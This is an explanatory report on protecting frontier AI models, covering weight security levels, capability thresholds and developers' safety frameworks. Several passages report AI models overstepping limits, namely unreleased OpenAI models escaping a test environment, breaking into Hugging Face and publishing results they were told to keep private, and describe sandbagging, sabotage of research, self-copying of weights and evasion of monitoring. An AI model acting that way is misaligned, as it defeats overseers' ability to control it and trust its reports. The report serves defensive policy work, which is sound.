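# Protecting dangerous AI capabilities: information security, alignment evidence and outside assurance

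## What the protections are for

The protections around a frontier AI model keep its most dangerous abilities from doing harm. They consist of security against theft, limits on what users can get the model to do, and work to make the model behave as its developer intends. In late 2023, AI companies first wrote down which protections they would need and at what point. California has since required the largest developers by law to publish such a plan.

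### Weights, capabilities and developers

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called model weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns its inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model and train it further to change how it behaves.

The research organisation RAND (2024) singled out the weights as the thing to guard because they contain the result of everything expensive about developing a model. It cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which might be worked out from the weights, and the computing power to run the copy. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write; a thousand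 is about 750 words). Those are 2024 prices, but the argument depends on the very large gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Research secrets are worth stealing too, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, treat them as a separate and harder problem because they are in people's heads as well as on servers.

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. That level keeps changing, so a law needs a more stable definition. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Because a fixed number quickly becomes outdated, the law also requires a state department to review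 the definition every year.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control. The term applies regardless of anyone's intent, since the same knowledge of biology may serve a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. How much harm counts as catastrophic is a matter of choice. SB 53 sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, had in mind thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. SB 53 also requires that the harm come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or that evades its developer's or user's control.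 A model that coaches a human hacker step by step therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage the hacker does.

### Three routes to harm

A dangerous capability can lead to harm in three ways: someone steals the model's weights, a user with ordinary access gets the model to help with an attack, or the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. Information security protects against theft. Misuse safeguards protect against harmful use by people with ordinary access. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and monitors accounts. Alignment protects against harmful actions by the model itself. It is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching.

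These protections depend on one another too much for a developer to assign each to a separate team and add up the results.

Safeguards against misuse depend on the security of the weights. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies the weights leaves them behind. Refusals do travel with the weights, but the thief can train them away. Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, cites experiments in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from two versions of Meta's Llama 2, a model with public weights. Those models were small by today's standards, and the experiments date from 2023 and 2024. But the reasoning does not depend much on size, because models learn to refuse through training, and anyone who holds the weights can train them again. Even a model that no user could trick would therefore be unsafe if stolen.

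Security in turn depends on alignment. A security perimeter keeps outsiders out, but the model is inside it. Developers now give models a large share of their own work; Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* cites Anthropic's figure that models write over 80% of its internal code. A misaligned model in that position could do what a disloyal employee could do. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists sabotaging AI research, copying the model's own weights to outside hardware, and winning human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Transformer adds that a model might fudge numbers or steer researchers towards dead ends. This would be hard to catch in research, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

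Alignment also depends on security. An insider, meaning a person who abuses legitimate access, could strip the safety training from a well-behaved model or direct the model to hand over its own weights. Good alignment during testing is therefore worth little if someone can tamper with the model afterwards. Alignment also doesn't replace misuse safeguards, at least if it means doing what the user asks, because some users ask for terrible things.

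### Training, internal use and release

Three events change who can do harm with a model. Training creates the weights. Internal deployment lets the developer's own staff and systems use the model. Release gives outsiders access, either through a service the developer runs or by publishing the weights, which makes it an open-weight model. SB 53 uses "deploy" more narrowly than everyday usage does, to mean making a model available to a third party, and deals with internal use in separate provisions.

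Much early AI safety policy focused on testing before release. METR traces this focus to consumer products, which are tested for crash safety or choking hazards before sale because they mainly endanger buyers and so pose little danger until they are sold. METR thinks dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology are the better comparison, because society demands strict security for them long before anyone uses them.

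A held model, one that the developer has trained but not released, is exposed to all three routes. Thieves can steal it. Staff can misuse it, often more easily than the public could, because researchers work with "helpful-only" variants that lack the usual refusals. The model can also act on its own, during internal use or even training. This argument was largely a warning when METR published it in January 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that model versions never released to the public had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Transformer reports that OpenAI made a second disclosure the same week, that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly.

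METR also points out that the risk of theft lasts as long as a model's weights exist, even if nobody ever runs them. A developer can end misuse by customers by withdrawing the model from its public service. Stopping internal use ends misuse by staff and the model's opportunities to act. But the risk of theft remains after both steps, and in this sense training is harder to reverse than a release through a service. Publishing the weights is harder still to reverse, and RAND observes that securing particular copies no longer has any value once a model is public. So security has to be ready before the training run that needs it, whereas a developer can still build misuse safeguards while it holds the model back.

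Secrecy about a model gives it a little protection, as METR concedes, and a developer can hardly study a model's dangers or test its safeguards without running it. The argument for early protection is that developers shouldn't treat an unreleased model as harmless, which still allows careful internal use.

### If-then commitments

Strong protections are costly and most models do not need them, so developers have to decide when to start using them. The field settled on the if-then commitment: if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

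Karnofsky's detailed example is chemical and biological weapons. Only a small share of people know how to make one, and few of those want to. An AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove the first limit. He therefore sets the "if" at a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has perhaps a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. He calls this ability a tripwire; the more common term is capability threshold.

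The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice out of it, and may store the model only where a terrorist or terrorist organisation would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model, or even store it.

The example's storage condition specifies an adversary. This matters because security that is good enough against terrorists may be far from good enough against a foreign intelligence service. The example doesn't cover the third route to harm, which is what the model might do unprompted. A commitment for that case would need a different "if", such as the model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources, and a different "then".

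Karnofsky's main argument for the format is that people who disagree about the risk can still agree on the commitment, since someone who expects the dangerous capability next year can expect protections then, and someone who thinks it will never come expects to pay for little beyond some testing. The format also gives a company's security team a target to plan towards. Its weakness is that it is hard to tell whether a model has the dangerous capability. The ideal test would give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can run that test. Developers use easier tasks instead and try to act some distance before the threshold, but Karnofsky grants that they will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. He also thinks the format suits sudden disasters better than harms that build up from many small incidents.

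The idea is a year older than his primer, and he credits the name to another paper. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, was consulting with several parties on what it named responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that such a policy states what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would have to stop. METR thinks a good policy covers the limits, the protections, the tests, the response when a model passes a limit, and a way for others to check that all this happens. One of METR's examples covers the third route: for a model able to replicate itself, it asks for security against theft by outsiders "or potentially even by the model itself". METR presented these policies as a first step for willing companies, with regulation to follow.

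Anthropic adopted the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's description appeared, and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. It based the policy's structure on the biosafety levels that govern work with dangerous pathogens, with stricter standards at each level. It also accepted that it would have to pause training if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its protections. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months.

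Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards, which it switched on in May 2025, but that the thresholds turned out to be blurry. Once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. In February 2026 the company replaced much of the old structure with public goals that it grades itself against. Semafor reported that it also dropped the pledge to pause, partly because it thought unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors kept going. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the critical commentator thezvi, reports that Karnofsky himself advocated the change and now considers the earlier, specific commitments a mistake. Meanwhile, part of the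 format has become law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds and the protections they attach to them, and to comply with what they publish, but it lets each company choose both.

### An invented example

This hypothetical example uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A developer has a model with one trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights fill one terabyte, consistent with RAND's description of frontier models. In normal operation, the developer's servers send out one million tokens a second, which is four megabytes of text at about four bytes per token. The model also performs ten million agent tasks a day, in which it takes a series of actions with tools such as a web browser or a command line. That is about 116 new tasks a second, far more than any staff could read.

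Tests now show that the model has crossed a threshold in cyber capability. Someone who steals the terabyte of model weights can use them to search for flaws in other people's software without any filter. A user might ask for a working attack and describe it as a security exercise. To finish one of its ten million daily tasks, the model might break into a system that nobody asked it to touch.

The developer's obligations at this point are less clear than in the weapons case. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that companies can adapt, requires developers to have security that stops most cybercrime organisations and insiders in place before they build a model that can help with chemical or biological weapons. For advanced cyber capability, the template first calls for a study of whether the model could cause catastrophic damage out of proportion to what it adds to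 cyber defence, or to the defences society already has. If it could, the developer should consider tighter security for the weights, further safety measures, or access for verified users only. The damage is hard to weigh against the benefit to defence because a defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, just as an attacker has to find it before exploiting it. The invented developer knows that its model has met the condition for action, but still has to work out what action to take.

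## Deciding which capabilities require which protections

To plan for a dangerous model, a developer has to identify the threat, specify the capability that would make it real, choose a test for that capability, and decide what protection the capability will require and when that protection must be in place. The hypothetical developer with the cyber model completed the first three steps, but its rules left the protection and its timing to further study.

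### From a threat to a requirement

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from the threat that terrorists will attack more often, and with more success, using known agents. The capability it links to that threat is meaningful help to a "novice", someone with a basic technical background, in making such an agent. OpenAI compares this help with what the same person could have done with the tools of 2021, so repeating what a search engine would have found then doesn't count.

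OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law, describes the test. OpenAI sets the scores that would signal danger, then runs automated evaluations before deployment. It also looks at slower evidence, such as experts' attempts to draw dangerous help out of the model and evaluations by outside parties.

OpenAI wants a model that crosses the threshold to have strong security during development and strong misuse safeguards before outsiders get access. This order matches the risks, since the model can be stolen during development but customers can't misuse it until they have access.

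OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Nuclear weapons are on a second list for further study, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and an attacker would need fissile material.

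Persuasion is more contested. OpenAI handles it through usage rules and investigations, and thinks monitoring after release will work better than testing before it. But *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) includes persuasion among its six candidate thresholds. The threshold would be a dramatic increase in the number of people a professional campaign can sway per dollar.

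OpenAI's documents also differ on how much harm counts as severe. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses figures close to California's much lower legal threshold. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law and still fall below the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*.

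### High and Critical

OpenAI has two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. The table gives them as they stood in version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025.

| Area | High | Protections at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known agent | Security; misuse safeguards before outside release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or makes an agent from start to finish through connected equipment with no human involved |
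| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Security; misuse safeguards for outside release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and runs new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
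| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

If a model reaches Critical capability in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

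Only the cybersecurity row has an alignment requirement at High. OpenAI reasons that a model that can break into well-defended systems might also get past the isolated environments and monitoring used to contain it. If the model also acts over long periods without direction, the company could lose its means of tracking every other risk. It's less clear why the self-improvement row has only a security requirement, since a model at that level would do much of the company's research and have many chances to sabotage it. OpenAI partly addresses this elsewhere in the framework, where it lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as a potential response to a model that is High or Critical in any area and can carry out a long attack without direction.

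High and Critical capabilities require safeguards at different times because they pose different kinds of danger. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI defined High as a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical as one that could open unprecedented ones. At High, much of the added danger comes from how many people can use the model. Keeping the model in-house removes most of that danger, provided nobody steals it and the staff use it with care. A Critical model may cause harm without being released, in which case safeguards added at release would be too late. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets of a Critical cyber model, and it fears that a model that automates AI research could produce new risks faster than people can find them.

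The Critical rule was weak in April 2025 because it did not yet contain a standard. OpenAI promised to stop until it had written one, so the strength of the promise depended on what OpenAI later wrote. The condition was met in September 2026, when OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind set some of their thresholds at similar levels. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and another for AI research. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Since Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, these thresholds have been less closely tied to fixed protections. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. One of them, as Karnofsky quoted it in 2024, covered a model that significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats. That is close to OpenAI's High threshold.

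### What makes a threshold usable

Karnofsky noted that companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them, and he proposed criteria for choosing thresholds. The capability should be part of a plausible account of how harm would happen. The protections against it should be hard to build, because a developer can adopt easy ones right away. The damage should be very large even after society has reacted, with a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. The threshold's wording should be precise enough to guide the design of a test. The capability should also be one that might emerge relatively soon.

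The damage criterion excludes some capabilities that might seem to meet it. A model that is very good at fraud could do a lot of harm at first, but banks would respond to the early cases by spending more on detection, quite possibly using the same kind of AI. Karnofsky would in principle also count the delay to beneficial uses against the protections, so a capability would have to do even more damage to require them.

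His criterion about tests relies on what he calls a limit eval, the hardest evaluation of a capability that a developer could in principle run within about a year. For biological weapons, it might test whether the model can guide an amateur through every step of a harmless task that is as difficult as making the weapon. This would be slow and expensive, but the developer can use cheaper tests to judge whether a model could pass it. If any model that can pass the limit eval can also pass a cheaper test, a model that fails the cheaper test probably lacks the dangerous capability.

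OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity meets these criteria well. The route to harm is clear, the protections are hard to implement, and an attack on industrial or military systems could easily cause more than $10 billion in damage. The threshold also lends itself to a limit eval in which evaluators give the model copies of hardened systems and no human help, then count the exploits it develops for previously unknown flaws. The count would be fairly objective because an exploit either works or doesn't. The threshold's requirement of "many" systems is imprecise, but evaluators could agree on a number beforehand.

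OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons is too vague, even though the threat behind it may be the better understood of the two. It specifies the person, the kind of weapon and the tools for comparison, but not how much help counts as "meaningful". Suppose a trial found that novices with the model completed 30% of the steps of a safe stand-in task, and novices without it completed 20%. One evaluator could call this meaningful help, another could object that neither group came close to finishing, and the threshold would give them no way to settle the disagreement. Karnofsky criticized nearly the same phrase in OpenAI's earlier framework. His own version puts numbers on the chance of success, the budget and the time. These are also hard to measure, but evaluators would be trying to measure the same thing.

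Vague wording in a capability threshold did little harm while models were weak, because a model that fails an easy test is far below the threshold on any reading. The wording becomes a problem once models pass the easy tests, as Anthropic found with its biology evaluations.

### Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

After testing a model for a capability, a developer may have good evidence that the model lacks it, good evidence that the model has it, or neither. The last outcome is common because most tests can give good evidence for only one of the two conclusions. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its evaluations can help rule a capability out, but that passing them does not show that a model has it.

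Under the precautionary rule, a developer that cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold applies the protections as though it had. OpenAI reports having done this with some models even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. Karnofsky reaches the same rule by arguing that once a model does well on the limit eval, no practical test remains that could provide reassurance, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act on that assumption.

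Under the rule, some harmless models get expensive protections, and some legitimate users meet unnecessary refusals. The argument for accepting these errors is that failing to protect a dangerous model is worse. A developer can remove an unnecessary safeguard next month, but it can't call back stolen weights or undo an attack. The rule also gives the developer a reason to build better tests, since only a better test will let it drop the extra protections. OpenAI's wording, though, is weaker than a fixed rule. The company presents the practice as an example of the safety margins it has applied, and it still makes decisions about thresholds through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI's own leaders makes a recommendation, which the company's top management can reject.

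A model's test score depends on its instructions, its tools and the software around it, and people keep finding better combinations after the test is over. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI proposes either finding a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. The cautious estimate may become necessary, because one of OpenAI's tentative risk tiers for loss of control describes a model that can reliably avoid detection across many kinds of evaluation. A developer could hardly use a reassuring result on those evaluations to show that its model was below that tier.

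Testing also takes time, and the model may improve in the meantime. Suppose the invented developer sets its cyber threshold at 60 points on some test, and the model gains two points a week in training. The developer tests every four weeks, needs three weeks to run the test and interpret the results, and needs another five to put the protections in place. If the model scores just under the score that triggers this work, twelve weeks will pass before the protections are ready, and the model will have gained another 24 points by then. The developer therefore has to set the trigger at 36 to have the protections in place by the time the model reaches 60.

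The margin depends on the pace of progress. If the model gained four points a week, the trigger would have to be at 12, where it would probably catch many harmless models. The developer could instead shorten the delay by testing more often or building the protections early. It could also pause training while it waits for the results, which removes the problem but slows development. A margin based on last year's pace is of little use if progress suddenly speeds up, and in November 2026 OpenAI published data suggesting that it had.

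### A common limit based on perplexity

The thresholds so far all begin with a known threat, but how well a model predicts text can be measured without one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers track this measure and agree on common limits tied partly to it. He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so a limit on prediction could catch an ability that nobody had thought to test for.

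Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next token. Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, 1.04, is the log-perplexity, also known as the cross-entropy loss. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 2.83, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69.

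OpenAI measures this on text kept out of training, using models that have had only pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. At about 0.76, its models began to answer long-open mathematical questions. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, and he concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

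The speed of the decline worried people as much as its level. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to OpenAI's figures for METR and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, some seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve reflects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. thezvi thinks an artefact is unlikely.

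Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. A News reports that they also want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

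Pachocki himself raised the objection that laboratories would struggle to compare their numbers. Developers use different training data and test data, and they divide text into tokens differently. Differences in tokens can change the score even when two models predict equally well. For example, if two models each have a total loss of 3.2 on a sentence, the one that divides it into four tokens has a loss per token of 0.80, while the one that divides it into three has a loss per token of 1.07 and looks much weaker. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested measuring the loss per byte of text, which would remove this effect. Microsoft could report a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and, unusually, has access to OpenAI's test set.

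That test set comes from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify the results, as the Greek outlet Infocom points out, citing TechCrunch. Publishing the test set would help only temporarily, because developers could then train on it. An independent body with a secret test set might avoid both problems, but it would need access to every laboratory's pretrained models.

The more serious objection is that perplexity doesn't capture the capabilities a model gains after pretraining. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to reason step by step. This can greatly improve what the model can do without changing its perplexity. Pachocki concedes this too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, focused on this objection in his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own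 loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but said it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His figures, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show that a model with lower loss can be less capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and the later o3 had 0.902. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

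Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss would encourage developers to game the number or shift effort to reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning could make matters worse, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to earn high scores in unintended ways. He would rather combine several checks: benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors working inside the company, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build the next one.

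These are strong objections to a limit on perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Perplexity is still useful as one signal among several. If it fell suddenly, a developer would know that its safety margin was out of date and that it should test sooner and more widely. The threat-based thresholds don't provide that warning. Perplexity may also be a better signal than computing power. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which appears to put them below California's definition of a frontier model.

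The proposal's larger gap is on the "then" side. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he did not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman's post a week later left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

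## Securing model weights against criminals and insiders

OpenAI requires strong security at its High threshold in all three areas it tracks. To implement that requirement, a developer has to decide which attackers it wants to stop. Measures that stop a hobbyist won't stop a criminal group willing to spend months on an attack, and many of them offer no protection against an employee who already has a password.

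### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND (2024) built the scale that most discussions of the subject now use. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and searched the public record for break-ins. They identified 38 ways to steal model weights, which they call attack vectors, and grouped them into nine categories. A thief can run unauthorised code on the developer's machines, use stolen credentials, break the system that checks credentials, or bypass it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. A thief can also exploit weaknesses specific to AI software, tap networks, enter the building, tamper with a supplier's products, or recruit an insider.

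RAND kept an attack vector on its list if someone had demonstrably used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it immature but likely, or if several experts reported cases that never became public. Many of the vectors are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The thieves who robbed the password company LastPass began by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

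RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). For each class and vector, the experts estimated on a scale of 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed against an ordinary technology company. RAND assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it blocks. For example, a defence against a vector that scored 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 3 for OC3 would first appear at SL3. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for the stronger ones, so a developer worried only about criminals can address them later. RAND also adjusted the lists with the experts' help, partly so that one failed defence would not expose the weights.

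| Level | Attackers the system should probably stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyists; mass attacks with no particular target |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic or moderate effort (OC2) | Skilled individual hackers; capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
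| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The handful of operations that the strongest states care about most |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL3 is the first level to cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A developer that reports reaching SL2 is therefore not claiming to be protected against its own staff.

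The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about details at SL3 and about fundamentals above that. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

The word "probably" in the table matters because the scores describe a single operation, and a valuable model will attract many. If each operation independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty would succeed is 64%. Strength in one category also doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a developer can encrypt everything and still lose the weights through a bribed technician.

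### SL3 as a working target

In 2024 RAND presented its lists of measures as a rough guide for security teams, not a standard. In 2026 it published a standard for SL3, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which sets out 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

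A list of numbered controls makes it easier to check whether a developer has done what it claims. Two companies could interpret advice to "restrict access to the weights" very differently and both believe they had followed it. With a common list, they at least have to answer the same questions. But the list can't show that a control works, and a developer could implement all 262 controls and still have a badly configured server.

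Even if SL3 takes only six months to build, a developer that waits for a test result before starting will finish too late. The invented developer with the cyber model allowed five weeks to put its protections in place. If it needed 26 weeks, the whole delay, including testing, would grow from 12 weeks to 33, and the model would gain 66 points in that time. The threshold is 60, so the developer would have to start work on SL3 before the model scored its first point. In practice, this means building SL3 because the developer expects a dangerous model, before any test shows that it has one.

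### The main controls and what they stop

The first of the most important controls in the 2024 benchmark for SL3 is to keep few copies of the weights. At SL2, a developer already keeps them on servers and off laptops. At SL3, it keeps them in a small number of centrally managed places, on machines that aren't also used for less secure work, and researchers can't make extra copies for convenience. This takes away a thief's easiest option, which is to find a less well-guarded copy. In May 2025, some researchers still had weights on their laptops, according to *Security*, a talk by the co-leader of an industry task force on SL5 (Thiergart, 2025).

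Limiting the number of people with access helps against outsiders as well as insiders, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account can do whatever the employee could. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts output. At most 50 should be able to work with the weights directly, on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to copy them. Nobody should have permanent access. These numbers were among the most disputed in the benchmark. Some experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

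Requiring approval from two people stops a lone insider or a hacker with one stolen account. RAND would require this for every change to sensitive code. Making a full copy of the weights would need several approvals, including one from a senior executive such as the head of information security. The rule works only if nobody can bypass it, for instance with an emergency button that forces a change through. It also fails if an attacker controls two employees' computers and approves the change overnight, so RAND adds a waiting period of about a day at SL4.

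AI models make it less clear who counts as a second person. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that it used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. That is reasonable for minor edits, but if one copy of a model writes a change to the code that guards the weights and another copy reviews it, the reviewer could share the writer's flaws or hidden aims and approve a harmful change. At least for that code, both approvers should be human.

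#### Interfaces that don't give the weights away

Very few of the people who need to use a model's weights need to read them. RAND's SL3 benchmark therefore bars even authorised staff from reading the weights directly and describes three restricted ways for them to work with the weights.

Under the most restrictive arrangement, staff can call only functions that the security team has checked. For example, a customer-facing service can accept and return text. Researchers training the model further can submit inputs, receive the results of the final layer, and send back the corrections that training requires. Checking functions is hard because some that look harmless can leak the weights. If a function returns a single weight, a researcher can call it a trillion times. A researcher allowed to define any loss function (the formula that scores a model's output during training) can choose one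 whose scores reveal the weights piece by piece.

Researchers who need more freedom can run any code they like on a server that strictly limits how much data comes out. Those who need still more can work in a room with no outside connections, where guards stop anyone from bringing in or taking out a storage device, but this is expensive and hard to extend to many people. RAND acknowledges that many existing ways of working fit none of the three arrangements, including those that use popular software for debugging models and studying their internals. For a developer whose researchers rely on such software, replacing it may well be the most disruptive part of SL3.

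#### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Malicious software or a dishonest administrator may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a secure enclave, a part of the hardware that keeps its contents hidden from the rest of the machine.

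An enclave protects the weights only if the code running inside it cannot leak them. RAND wants the key to be created in the enclave and never leave it, and the enclave to run only audited code that can output the model's answers and nothing else. If the enclave ran any program a researcher gave it, the researcher could write one that prints the weights.

The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips were immature and didn't protect against someone tampering with the hardware, so RAND placed it at SL4. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a general guide to securing AI systems, however, lists confidential computing among the basic measures. A developer aiming for SL3 has good reason to use it wherever its chips allow, since it protects the weights from people who can get into the server but not into the enclave.

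#### Insider programmes and attack exercises

Technical limits don't change whether an employee wants to steal the weights, and a spy trying to recruit that employee can be very persuasive. RAND explains that the recruiter can pose as anyone and choose a story that suits the target. The recruiter might appeal to transparency if the employee thinks the company is too secretive, or describe a plan to slow AI down if the employee fears it is moving too fast.

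An insider programme is meant to detect such an approach early. RAND recommends background checks for all employees and thorough screening every six months for those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. Staff should know that the company monitors their use of the weights, and should have an easy way to report suspicions. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of stealing data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest. Colleagues' reports can therefore help, but a developer can't rely on them alone. It can also plant honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when anyone opens it, although many experts doubt that these work.

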